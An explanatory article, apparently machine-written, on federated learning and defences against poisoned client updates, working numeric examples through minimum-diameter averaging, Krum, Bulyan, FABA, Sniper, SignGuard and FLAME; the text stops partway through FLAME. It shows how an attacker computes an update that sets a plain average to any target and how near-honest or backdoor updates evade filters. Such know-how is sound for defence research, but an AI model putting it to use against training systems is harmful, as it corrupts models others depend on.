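# Majority-subset selection in defences against poisoned updates in federated learning

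## Federated learning and poisoned updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without gathering that data in one place. These parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to the model, called an update, to a central server that coordinates the training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name at Google, with phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. For example, a keyboard that predicts the next word learns best from what people really type, which includes passwords and private messages. By 2019 Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its classifier for the phrase "Hey Siri", according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent,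 Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

Clients keep their training data, so the server cannot inspect it or easily check that a client trained as instructed. A client can therefore send a poisoned update that damages the model or plants some behaviour in it. Many defences average only the updates from a presumed honest majority.

### One training round

Training consists of many rounds. In the template that Avent and colleagues give, each round has five steps:

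1. The server picks a sample of the available clients. Phones usually qualify only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The chosen clients download the current model, which is a long list of numbers (its parameters), written w.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent: it works out from a small batch of examples which way to shift the parameters to reduce the error, takes a small step that way, and repeats. Client i then sends back its update x_i, the difference between the parameters it ended with and those it started from.
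4. The server combines the n updates it has received into one, ignoring clients that are too slow to answer.
5. The server adds the combined update to w, and the next round begins.

The function that the server applies in step 4 is the aggregation rule. The standard choice is a weighted average, and the algorithm built on it is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced along with the name of the field. A client's weight λ_i is its share of all the training examples in the round, so a client with 600 examples counts twice as much as one with 300. The new model is

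w + λ_1 x_1 + λ_2 x_2 + … + λ_n x_n.

The weights add up to one, so averaging the clients' finished models gives the same result. Much of the theory simplifies further by giving every client the weight 1/n.

FedAvg reduces communication by letting clients take many steps between averages. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, a small neural network needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when each client took a single step per round, but only 20 when each client went through its data five times per round in batches of ten.

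Federated learning systems vary widely in size. For phone applications, Avent and colleagues give typical figures of a million to ten billion devices in total, with 50 to 5,000 taking part per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds before the model converges. When the clients are organisations, there may be between two and a hundred, and most take part in every round. An attacker who controls one phone may therefore get to send only one update, while an attacker who controls one of ten hospitals can supply a tenth of the average in every round if the hospitals are weighted equally.

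### Byzantine clients

A Byzantine client is one that may send any update, whether through malice or a fault. The term comes from research on reliable computer systems. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a group of generals who must reach a common decision although some of them may be traitors. Lamport has explained that he used a story to attract attention to the problem. He first made the generals Albanian, expecting no objections because Albania was then such a closed country, but changed them to Byzantine after a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that there were Albanians elsewhere.

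Federated learning keeps little of the Byzantine generals problem beyond its worst-case view of a faulty participant. The generals have to agree among themselves, whereas in federated learning one server, which the theory generally takes to be reliable, makes the decision. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that Byzantine participants know the aggregation rule, see everyone else's updates and can work together. It also lists causes of Byzantine behaviour that involve no malice, such as stalled processes and biases in how data are spread across machines.

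### Kinds of poisoning

Attacks differ in what the attacker tampers with. In data poisoning, the attacker changes a client's training data and lets the training run as usual. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues had malicious clients relabel every picture of an aeroplane as a bird. The experiment used 50 clients, five in each round, and pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The share of aeroplanes that the final model recognised fell by about 10 percentage points when 10% of the clients were malicious, and by 73 when 40% were. The attacker needs no skill and doesn't have to know what kind of model is being trained or alter the software.

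In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself. A client whose honest training yields the update (2, 1) might send (−20, −10) instead, which pushes the model hard in the opposite direction. More refined attacks compute the most damaging update. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) treat choosing the false parameters as an optimisation problem that aims for a high error rate in the shared model.

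Model poisoning is more powerful than data poisoning, since a client that can send any update can also send the one that poisoned data would have produced. Avent and colleagues therefore conclude that a defence that stopped model poisoning by an attacker with full sight of the model would stop data poisoning too. Researchers disagree about how dangerous data poisoning is by itself. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites work finding that mislabelled data can have very little effect in federated learning, because averaging dilutes it. The results of Tolpegin and colleagues are compatible with this when few clients mislabel data. Recognition of dogs did not suffer when one client in 50 relabelled dogs as cats, but it fell by 25 points when 20% of clients did, so dilution does not protect against many such clients.

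Attacks also differ in their aim. Untargeted poisoning, such as the attacks of Fang and colleagues, is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this availability poisoning, because it can make a model unusable, and notes that ordinary accuracy checks usually reveal it. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a trigger the attacker chose. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier that labels all cars with a racing stripe as birds. The malicious client trains on a mixture of correctly labelled pictures and striped cars labelled "bird", so the model stays accurate on everything else and a general accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the fault. The stripe is part of the car itself, whereas some other backdoors require someone to add a small pattern to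 the image file.

Relabelling aeroplanes as birds fits neither description exactly, because the attack has no trigger but leaves most classes unharmed. When 40% of clients relabelled dogs as cats, the model stopped recognising dogs altogether, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Researchers usually call such attacks targeted, though some also use the term for backdoors.

### One client against a plain average

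A plain average offers no protection against even one Byzantine client. Blanchard and colleagues prove this for every weighted sum in which no weight is zero. Let S be the weighted sum of all the other updates, and let U be any vector that client n would like the server to obtain. The client sends

x_n = (U − S) / λ_n,

and the server computes S + λ_n x_n = S + (U − S) = U.

Suppose three honest clients send the updates (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), which average to (2, 2). A fourth client is an attacker that wants the average of all four updates, each weighted 1/4, to be (−5, 0). It multiplies this target by four and subtracts the sum of the honest updates, (6, 6), so it sends (−26, −6). Adding honest clients does not prevent the attack, because with a thousand clients the attacker can multiply the target by a thousand instead.

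The proof assumes that the attacker knows S. In *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) consider this usually unrealistic, but they point out that the attacker can often estimate S. The server sends out the new model every round, so a client that took part can subtract the old model and its own contribution from the new model to obtain the previous round's S. Late in training, this is close to the current S because S changes little between rounds. The attack can still work with an imperfect estimate. If the client uses S′ in place of S, the server obtains U + S − S′, which differs from U by exactly the error in the estimate. Even S′ = 0 yields U plus the honest clients' contribution, which is small once the model has nearly converged.

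The estimate is worse when the server samples different clients each round, and Blanco-Justicia and colleagues expect the damage to last only a few rounds, perhaps one, unless the attacker repeats the attack. In the example, the false update is about 27 units long and the longest honest one is little more than 4, so a server that compared the updates before averaging them would have detected it.

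### Distance and cosine similarity

An update is a vector with one coordinate for each model parameter. The MNIST network mentioned above has about 1.66 million parameters, but two coordinates are enough to show how a server can compare updates.

The Euclidean distance between two updates is the ordinary straight-line distance: subtract one from the other coordinate by coordinate, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two updates. It is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, divided by the product of the two lengths, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Here are five updates compared with the update (3, 4), whose length is 5:

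| Update | Distance from (3, 4) | Cosine similarity with (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| (6, 8) | 5 | 1 |
| (−1, 7) | 5 | 0.71 |
| (−3, −4) | 10 | −1 |
| (30, 40) | 45 | 1 |

Cosine similarity ignores length. The updates (6, 8) and (30, 40) both have a cosine similarity of 1 with (3, 4), although (30, 40) would move the model ten times as far as (3, 4). If a server checked only cosine similarity, a client could gain as much influence as it liked by scaling up any update whose direction passed the check.

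Distance does reflect length, but it does not show where the difference lies. The updates (6, 8) and (−1, 7) are equally far from (3, 4), yet (6, 8) points in the same direction and is twice as long, while (−1, 7) points 45 degrees away. More detail is lost with a million coordinates. A change of 1 in a single parameter and a change of 0.001 in each of a million parameters both give a distance of 1, but they may affect the model quite differently.

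Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank pairs of updates from closest to farthest in the same order when all updates have the same length. For updates of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity.

### Why honest updates differ

Updates differ even among honest clients. If every client drew its examples at random from one common pool, chance would still make the samples, and therefore the updates, differ slightly. In practice the differences are much larger, because each client's data reflect a particular person, place or institution. These differences between honest clients' data are called heterogeneity.

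Avent and colleagues sort the differences between clients' data into several kinds. People write the same words with different slants and stroke widths. Some labels are common in one place and absent in another. Kangaroos, for example, appear in Australia and in zoos. The same label can also cover very different things, as "house" does around the world. Sometimes the same input needs different labels, because two people who have typed the same words may want different next words. Clients also hold very different amounts of data.

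A model with a single parameter shows how this affects the updates. Suppose the model predicts one number w for everybody, and two honest clients hold equal amounts of data, averaging 2 at client A and 8 at client B. With squared error, training at each client moves w towards that client's own average, and the best value for both together is 5. At w = 5, client A still sends a negative update and client B a positive one of the same size, with a cosine similarity of −1. The two cancel in the average, so the model stays at 5 however long training continues. The sum of the honest updates can therefore be close to zero late in training while each of them remains large.

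Something similar happens in large models. McMahan and colleagues tested FedAvg on a deliberately extreme split of the MNIST digits, in which most of the 100 clients held examples of only two digits. Training on a client with only threes and sevens lowers the score that the model gives to every other digit, including zeros and ones, while training on a client with only zeros and ones lowers the scores for threes and sevens. Averaging still produced an accurate model, but more slowly. With five passes over the data per round, in batches of ten, the network reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds on shuffled data and in 229 rounds on the two-digit split.

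The honest spread, meaning how far honest updates lie from their own average, thus depends heavily on who the clients are. Measurements from real use are harder to find than laboratory ones. Most experiments create heterogeneity by dividing an existing dataset by label, as the two-digit split does, whereas real clients probably differ in several of these ways at once. In 2019 Avent and colleagues listed how real clients' data differ as one of the field's important open problems.

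## The common design: score, select, average

A server can use only the updates themselves to decide whether to exclude one like (−26, −6) from the average, as Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning*. Many defences therefore use majority-subset selection, in which the server finds a large group of similar updates and averages only those, on the presumption that they come from the honest majority.

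### Three choices

Let x_1, …, x_n be the updates that the server receives in one round, and let f be the number of Byzantine ones it assumes among them. A defence of this kind consists of three choices:

1. A score. The server compares the updates with one another, usually by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity, and computes a number for each update or for each possible group of updates.
2. A selection rule, which turns the scores into a set S of clients to keep. S usually has n − f members. Some defences instead sort the updates into clusters and keep a cluster that holds more than half of them.
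3. An average over the selected subset. With |S| for the number of clients in S, the server computes F(x_1, …, x_n) = (1/|S|) × (the sum of x_i over all i in S).

Each selected client thus has a weight of 1/|S| and every other client has a weight of zero, with the selection depending on the updates. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues that one client can control any weighted sum therefore doesn't apply, since it requires nonzero weights that are fixed in advance. An attacker who sends an enormous update to outweigh everyone else risks having that update excluded from the average.

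How to select updates and how to combine them are separate choices. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025), for instance, defines a rule that selects a tight group of n − f updates but then takes a kind of median of the group instead of its average.

### Minimum-diameter averaging

The purest form of the design scores whole groups. Call the distance between the two most distant members of a group its diameter:

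diam(S) = the largest ‖x_i − x_j‖ over all i and j in S.

Minimum-diameter averaging checks every group of n − f updates and averages the one with the smallest diameter. It requires n ≥ 2f + 1, so that honest updates outnumber Byzantine ones.

Suppose the model has one parameter and there are seven clients. Five honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.7, which average to 1.16. Two attackers both send −5, which lowers the plain average of all seven to −0.6. With f = 2, the server looks for the tightest group of five. There are 21 such groups, but with single numbers the server can sort them and check only runs of five neighbours, because skipping a number never makes a group narrower.

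| Group | Diameter | Average |
|---|---|---|
| −5, −5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 | 6.1 | −1.42 |
| −5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 6.2 | −0.18 |
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.16 |

The last group wins easily, and the server obtains exactly the honest average.

The rule limits the damage from poisoned updates, though it does not always recover the honest average. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*. The n − f honest updates are themselves one of the candidate groups, so the selected group cannot have a larger diameter than theirs. The selected group and the honest group each leave out f clients, so they share at least n − 2f members, which is at least one. Any poisoned update in the selected group is therefore within one honest diameter of some honest update, and within two honest diameters of all of them.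 At most f of the n − f selected updates can be poisoned, so the result differs from the honest average by at most 2f/(n − f) times the honest diameter. For the seven clients, that limit is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, whatever two numbers the attackers send.

### Where the rule comes from

The idea is older than federated learning. In 1984 and 1985 Peter Rousseeuw introduced the minimum volume ellipsoid, a way to estimate the centre of a set of measurements when some of them may be badly wrong. The method finds the smallest ellipsoid by volume that covers at least h of the n data points, where h is more than half of n, and uses its centre as the estimate.

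Outliers can escape a filter that discards points far from the ordinary average, because they shift the average and inflate the apparent spread. Van Aelst and Rousseeuw, in *Minimum Volume Ellipsoid*, give an example from a Philips factory, where engineers took nine measurements on each of 677 thin metal parts for television sets. Ordinary distances showed no serious anomaly, but distances from the centre of the ellipsoid revealed a strongly deviating group, from part 491 to part 565. With h close to half of n, nearly half of the data must be corrupt to push the estimate arbitrarily far away, and no method that treats all linear rescalings of the data alike can tolerate more corruption.

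*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) defined the minimum-diameter rule for machine learning under the name Brute, and described it only as "reminiscent" of Rousseeuw's estimator. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (2020) likewise says only that the two use the same principle. Other papers credit Rousseeuw with the rule itself. One is *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019), which calls the rule minimum-diameter averaging.

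The careful version is right, because volume and diameter differ. For single numbers, the two methods pick the same group, although Rousseeuw's takes the group's midpoint, which would be 1.25 for the five honest clients. For a neural network, groups can still be compared by diameter but not by volume. A model has far more parameters than there are clients, so any group of updates fits inside an ellipsoid so flat that its volume is practically zero.

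### Cost, and the choice of f

Checking every group quickly becomes impractical. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault calculate that 57 clients with f = 27 give about 1.4 × 10^16 groups, which would take more than five months per round to check at a billion groups a second. They used the rule only as a benchmark in small experiments. The search needs less computation when f is small. For example, 50 clients with f = 5 give about 2.1 million groups. The 2019 paper uses the rule in a working system and reports reasonable overhead. Krum and related methods avoid the search by scoring updates one at a time or clustering them.

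The server also has to choose f without knowing how many attackers there are. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, say that several well-known defences require knowing this number, and doubt that practical systems can meet that requirement.

Overestimating the number of attackers is safer than underestimating it. If the server assumes three attackers among the seven clients, it keeps 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, drops the honest 1.7, and gets an average of 1.03 instead of 1.16. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves, for a standard definition of robustness, that a rule that is robust against some number of Byzantine clients is equally robust against any smaller number.

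Underestimating the number of attackers can be worse than having no defence. If the server assumes one attacker, it must keep six numbers, including at least one −5. The six with the smallest diameter, 6.2, are both attackers' numbers and the four lowest honest ones. Replacing one attacker's number with the honest 1.7 would increase the diameter to 6.7. The server therefore discards the honest 1.7 and obtains an average of −0.98, which is further from the honest average than the −0.6 from plain averaging.

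### Four premises

Whatever score and selection rule a defence uses, the design depends on four premises:

1. Most of the updates counted in a round are honest.
2. Honest updates resemble one another more than they resemble poisoned ones.
3. An update close to the majority does little harm.
4. The server can compare individual updates.

Nothing about 0.8 or −5 marks it as honest or poisoned. If one attacker had registered five clients and sent the five numbers between 0.8 and 1.7, while two honest clients sent −5, the server would make the same selection and obtain the same 1.16. The result depends on which updates are in the majority in that round, even if most of the people or institutions taking part are honest.

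Now suppose that all seven clients are honest, but two are hospitals with unusual patients, whose data give updates of −5. The right answer is then the plain average, −0.6, but the defence has discarded both hospitals' updates. Zhang and colleagues write that robust aggregation schemes assume poisoned updates lie geometrically far from benign ones, and warn that the geometric methods can fail when clients' data differ.

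Older convergence proofs quantify how similar honest updates must be. For minimum-diameter averaging, the 2019 paper requires that the standard deviation of the honest updates, multiplied by 2f/(n − f), stay below the length of the true gradient, which is the update that honest clients would send on average. This condition becomes harder to satisfy as training succeeds, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the differences between clients may not. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proves that no aggregation rule can meet a condition of this type throughout training if clients add random noise to their updates for privacy. The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, so a defence that violates it may still work.

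An attacker can also send a number close to the honest ones. If both attackers send 0.3 instead of −5, the tightest five numbers are 0.3, 0.3, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1. The server keeps both attackers' numbers, drops the honest 1.2 and 1.7, and gets an average of 0.70. This is within the limit of 0.72 from the honest average, but plain averaging would have come closer, at 0.91. The design accepts errors of this size because its third premise is that they are too small to matter. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault questioned this from the start, because distance does not show where two updates differ.

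Finally, the server has to receive the seven numbers separately. Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that gives the server the sum of the updates but no single update. The server would then receive only −4.2, the same sum it would get if all seven clients sent −0.6.

A server that holds some clean data of its own can judge updates against those data, and then no longer needs an honest majority.

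### Neighbouring rules

Several other defences also reduce the influence of outliers without selecting a majority of whole updates. Here is what they do with the original seven numbers, for f = 2:

| Rule | Treatment of the seven numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | Averages the tightest five | 1.16 |
| Mean around median | Averages the five nearest to the median | 1.16 |
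| Median | Takes the middle number | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the two lowest and the two highest, averages the rest | 0.97 |
| Geometric median | Same as the median for single numbers | 1.00 |
| Norm clipping, limit 2 | Changes each −5 to −2, averages all seven | 0.26 |

The results look alike because the example has only one parameter. With several parameters, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the mean around the median select and average separately for each one, so a client may be selected for one parameter and not for the next. The result can therefore differ from the average of any group of clients' updates. For example, the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have the coordinate-wise median (0, 0, 0), but the coordinates of every average of these updates add up to one.

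Filtering each parameter separately also has an advantage. *Cronus* (2019) explains that a defence which judges whole updates can miss one that matches the honest average except in one very large coordinate. A trimmed mean would discard that value if it were among the extremes. Bulyan, a defence related to Krum, filters both whole updates and individual parameters.

The geometric median is the point z with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Unless z coincides with one of the updates, it is a weighted average in which the weight of client i's update x_i is proportional to 1/‖z − x_i‖. An update ten times as far from z gets a tenth of the weight. The geometric median is therefore a soft version of the design, in which the server reduces the weight of suspicious clients, but never to zero.

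Norm clipping averages all the updates instead of selecting some. The server first shortens every update that is longer than some limit, leaving its direction unchanged. It never compares clients, so it does not need honest updates to be alike, but attackers always keep some influence. A variant called centred clipping limits how far each update may lie from a guess at the honest average. Farhadkhani and colleagues consider it impractical because the server needs a good initial guess and must know in advance how much honest updates vary.

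### Names in the literature

Surveys group these rules in different ways. Zhang and colleagues find "implicit voting majority rules" in Krum, Bulyan, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, meaning that an update far from the others has to follow the majority. The comparison with voting is exact in one case, when all honest clients send the same update. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that minimum-diameter averaging then returns that update, as a majority vote would.

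*Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) uses the broader label "filtering schemes", which also covers median-based rules. Li and colleagues separate "statistical feature-based" methods such as Krum from "clustering-based" ones, but a defence that keeps only the largest cluster follows the same three steps.

Zhao, Shi and colleagues' *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* describes defences by the boundary they draw around a trusted region. A hard boundary excludes every update outside it, while a soft one only reduces the weight of those updates. The paper places the geometric median among the hard boundaries, although the geometric median gives distant updates less weight rather than excluding them. The label does fit the medoid, the submitted update with the smallest total distance to the others, which El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault call GeoMed.

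## How Krum, Bulyan, FLAME and related defences choose their subset

Practical defences avoid the search through every group that minimum-diameter averaging requires. They score each update separately, remove outliers one after another, or sort the updates into clusters. Most are easy to follow with the seven numbers from before: 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.7 from honest clients and two values of −5 from attackers, with f = 2.

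### Krum

Krum scores an update by the distance to its nearest neighbours. Blanchard and colleagues named it after a Bulgarian khan who made war on the Byzantine Empire. In each round the server takes three steps:

1. For each update x_i, it computes the squared Euclidean distance to every other update.
2. It adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances. The sum is the score of x_i.
3. It uses the update with the lowest score as the result of the round and ignores the rest. In a tie, the client with the smaller identification number wins.

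With seven updates and f = 2, each score covers three neighbours:

| Number | Three nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 | 1.1, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.09 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.21 |
| 1.7 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 1.10 |
| −5 (each) | −5, 0.8, 1.0 | 69.64 |

The server therefore obtains 1.0. Each attacker is at distance zero from the other, but the score also counts two more neighbours, and the nearest are honest numbers about six units away.

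The score leaves out distant updates to stop one attacker from using an extreme update to get another attacker's update chosen. If the server instead picked the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, one attacker could send −100 and the other −15.7, the average of all seven updates. No point has a smaller total squared distance than the average, so the server would pick −15.7. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a rule of this kind withstands one attacker but not two who cooperate. Under Krum, −15.7 gets a score of about 833, because its three nearest neighbours are all honest updates far from it.

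Krum requires n to be greater than 2f + 2. An update and its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours make up n − f − 1 updates, which is more than half of n exactly when this condition holds. So although the server keeps only one update, it chooses that update by how close it is to the others in a majority.

Krum's computing time grows in proportion to n²(d + log n), where n is the number of clients and d is the number of parameters. Krum spends nearly all of that time computing distances between pairs of updates, and each distance requires a pass over all d coordinates. With 57 clients and f = 27, minimum-diameter averaging would take months per round, while Krum needs only 1,596 distances and some sorting.

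### The versions of Multi-Krum

Krum discards all but one of the honest updates, and a single update is noisier than an average of many. Multi-Krum instead averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 5, it keeps the five honest numbers and returns 1.16, the same result as minimum-diameter averaging.

Several slightly different rules go by this name. In their preprint, Blanchard and colleagues pick one update with Krum, remove it from the list and repeat until they have m updates. This multiplies the computing time by m. It also requires n − m to be greater than 2f + 2, which rules out a second pick when there are seven clients and f = 2. They also mention a faster alternative, which computes the scores once and keeps the m best updates. Later papers usually mean this one-pass version.

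Sources differ on m, the number of updates that Multi-Krum averages. *Fast and Secure Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2019) allows at most n − f − 2. In the example, that limit is three updates (1.0, 1.1 and 1.2), whose average is 1.10. The software library described in Calicarpa's *Krum / Multi-Krum* also uses n − f − 2 by default. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on m = n − f, which gives the average of five updates in the example.

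*Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the Krum paper by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, also used m = n − f in its experiments. In a published review, a NeurIPS referee called this "a strongly omniscient choice", because a real server doesn't know how many attackers there are. The objection applies to plain Krum as well, since f determines how many neighbours count towards a score. El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui regard f as a contract between the defence's designer and its user, under which the system is safe as long as the real number of Byzantine clients does not exceed f. Their example is a data centre where about 1% of machines fail each day, which would make f = 0.01n reasonable. An operator can measure a failure rate but has no comparable record for predicting the number of attackers.

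Definitions of the Krum score differ in how many neighbours they count. The widely used federated learning library Flower counts the n − f − 2 nearest neighbours (*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*). Bareilles and colleagues count the n − f nearest points including the update itself, which makes four neighbours in the example instead of three. The score for 1.0 then includes the distant 1.7, and Krum selects 1.2 instead. When the server averages five updates, both scores lead to the same selection because they rank the honest numbers ahead of −5.

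A larger m makes training faster when nobody attacks. El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui estimate that Multi-Krum trains at roughly m/n the speed of plain averaging, so with 100 clients, f = 10 and m = 88, the server would lose about an eighth of that speed. Bareilles and colleagues find that practitioners generally prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, and cite several experiments in which Multi-Krum was faster and more robust.

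### Bulyan's second filter

Bulyan, which El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault introduced in 2018, filters first by client and then by parameter, to catch values that are extreme in a single coordinate. *FedGraM* (2025), a paper about a later defence, sets out the procedure as follows:

1. The server applies a base rule, such as Krum, to the updates it has received. It moves the update closest to the rule's output into a selected set. With Krum, this is simply the winning update.
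2. It repeats the first step on the remaining updates until the selected set has n − 2f members.
3. For each parameter separately, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values nearest to that median.

Bulyan needs n to be at least 4f + 3, so it can't handle two attackers with seven clients and would need eleven. With seven clients and one attacker, the server selects five updates and averages three values per parameter. Suppose the five selected updates contain the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 8 for some parameter. The median is 1.1, and the three nearest values are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average to 1.1. The 8 has no effect, even though the update that contained it passed the first filter.

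The condition on n ensures that the selected set has at least 2f + 3 updates. At most f of them are poisoned, so in the last step more than half of the values for each parameter are honest. The median of all the selected values for a parameter must then lie within the range of the honest ones.

This protection requires many more honest clients than Krum does. Ten hospitals could use Krum with f = 3, but Bulyan only with f = 1. Bulyan also discards more information. With 100 clients and f = 10, it selects 80 updates, then averages 60 of the 80 values for each parameter. Those 60 values may come from different clients for different parameters.

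The computing time grows as n²d. The repetition adds little, because the server can compute the distances between updates once and reuse them after each removal. El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui also propose Multi-Bulyan, which replaces the repeated picks with one pass of Multi-Krum and then, for each parameter, averages the m − 2f values nearest the median. For the same 100 clients, it would select 88 updates and average 68 values.

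### Removing outliers and searching for cliques

*FABA* (2019) removes bad updates one at a time instead of collecting good ones. The server averages all the updates, removes the one farthest from the average, and repeats this with the rest until it has removed the assumed number of Byzantine updates. It then uses the average of those that are left.

The seven numbers average −0.6. Each −5 is 4.4 away from this average, while the 1.7 is only 2.3 away, so the server removes one −5. The average rises to 0.13, and the other −5 is now the farthest from it. After the server removes that one too, the average is 1.16.

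Recalculating the average after every removal is important. If the attackers sent −100 and −5 instead, the first average would be about −14.2, and −5 would be nearer to it than any honest number. A server that removed the two most distant numbers together would lose −100 and the honest 1.7, keep −5, and end up with an average of −0.18. FABA removes −100 first, which moves the average back towards the honest numbers and leaves −5 as the most distant number.

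Like Krum, FABA needs an estimate of the number of attackers, but it requires less computation because it never compares pairs of clients. In each pass, the server computes the distance from each remaining update to their average. With 100 clients and f = 10, this takes 955 distance computations, while Krum takes 4,950 to compare every pair.

A server can also set a distance limit and let the number of selected clients vary. Sniper, a defence proposed by Cao, Chang and colleagues in *Understanding Distributed Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (2019), links two clients' models if they are close enough together. It then looks for the largest clique, which is the largest set of models that are all linked to one another, and averages only those models.

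With a limit of 1, this search finds the five honest numbers among the seven, because no two of them differ by more than 0.9. The two attackers form a clique of only two. With a limit of 0.5, the largest clique would be 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the server would lose the honest 1.7. The limit plays the role that f plays in Krum, and the server has to choose it even though the typical distance between updates changes during training.

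Clique search reverses minimum-diameter averaging by fixing the largest permitted diameter and looking for the biggest group within it. The two methods require similar amounts of computation. The worst-case running time of every known algorithm for finding the largest clique grows exponentially with the number of clients, although a search among a few dozen models is often manageable. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, Sniper reduced the success rate of attacks to about 2% even when a third of the participants were attackers.

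### Scoring by the main direction of disagreement

Distances count every coordinate equally. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) introduced Divide-and-Conquer, which instead measures how far each update lies from the average along the direction in which the updates differ most. If several attackers push the model the same way, they add to the spread in that direction, so measuring along it is likely to reveal them.

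Suppose four honest clients send (1, 1), (1, −1), (2, 0) and (0, 0), and two attackers both send (−5, 0). The average of all six is (−1, 0). Subtracting it leaves (2, 1), (2, −1), (3, 0) and (1, 0) for the honest clients and (−4, 0) for each attacker. The direction of greatest spread among these points is horizontal. Each update's score is the square of its position along that direction, which gives 4, 4, 9 and 1 for the honest clients and 16 for each attacker. The server removes the two updates with the highest scores, and the average of the rest is (1, 0), which is the honest average.

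Finding this direction over all the parameters of a large model takes a lot of computation. The server therefore draws a random sample of b coordinates, computes the direction and the scores from those alone, and removes the highest-scoring updates. The number it removes is f multiplied by a preset constant. It can repeat this with fresh samples, keeping only the clients whose updates are never removed. It then averages the full updates of the remaining clients. When b is far smaller than d, this takes much less work than comparing every pair of updates in full.

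*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes one version of the method that filters updates by the size of their projection, as in the example, and another that clusters the projected updates before choosing which to average.

### Clusters of signs and directions

SignGuard and FLAME do not need an exact value of f. They group similar updates and keep the largest group, so the size of the subset depends on the updates.

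SignGuard, which Xu, Huang and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies two tests. In the first, the server finds the median length of the updates and rejects any that are much shorter or longer; the original settings accept lengths from 0.1 to 3 times the median. The second test uses only the signs of the values. The server takes a random sample of coordinates and calculates what fraction of each update's values there are positive, zero and negative. For example, the sampled values (0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.4) give one half, one quarter and one quarter. The server then clusters the updates by these fractions and keeps the largest cluster. Some versions also cluster by each update's similarity to an earlier one.

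An update must pass both tests to enter the average. Before averaging, the server also shortens any accepted update that is longer than the median. The median length here is 1.2, so both values of −5 fail the length test because they are more than four times as long. They also fail the sign test, because five of the seven numbers are positive. The server cuts 1.7 to 1.2 and obtains an average of 1.06. This is slightly below the honest average of 1.16 because the length limit also affects honest clients.

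SignGuard needs little computation, because measuring lengths takes one pass over each update and the clustering uses only a few numbers per client. But the fractions of positive and negative values don't show which parameters are positive, so the sign test gives the same result for the updates (1, −1) and (−1, 1), although they point in opposite directions.

FLAME, which Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues published in 2022, is mainly a defence against backdoors. It has three stages:

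1. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of client models, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. It clusters the models with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that joins densely packed points and can leave isolated ones outside every cluster. FLAME requires a cluster to hold more than half of the clients, so there can be only one. The server rejects everything outside it.
2. It measures how far each client has moved the model and takes the median of these lengths as a limit. It shortens the accepted updates that exceed the limit, then averages.
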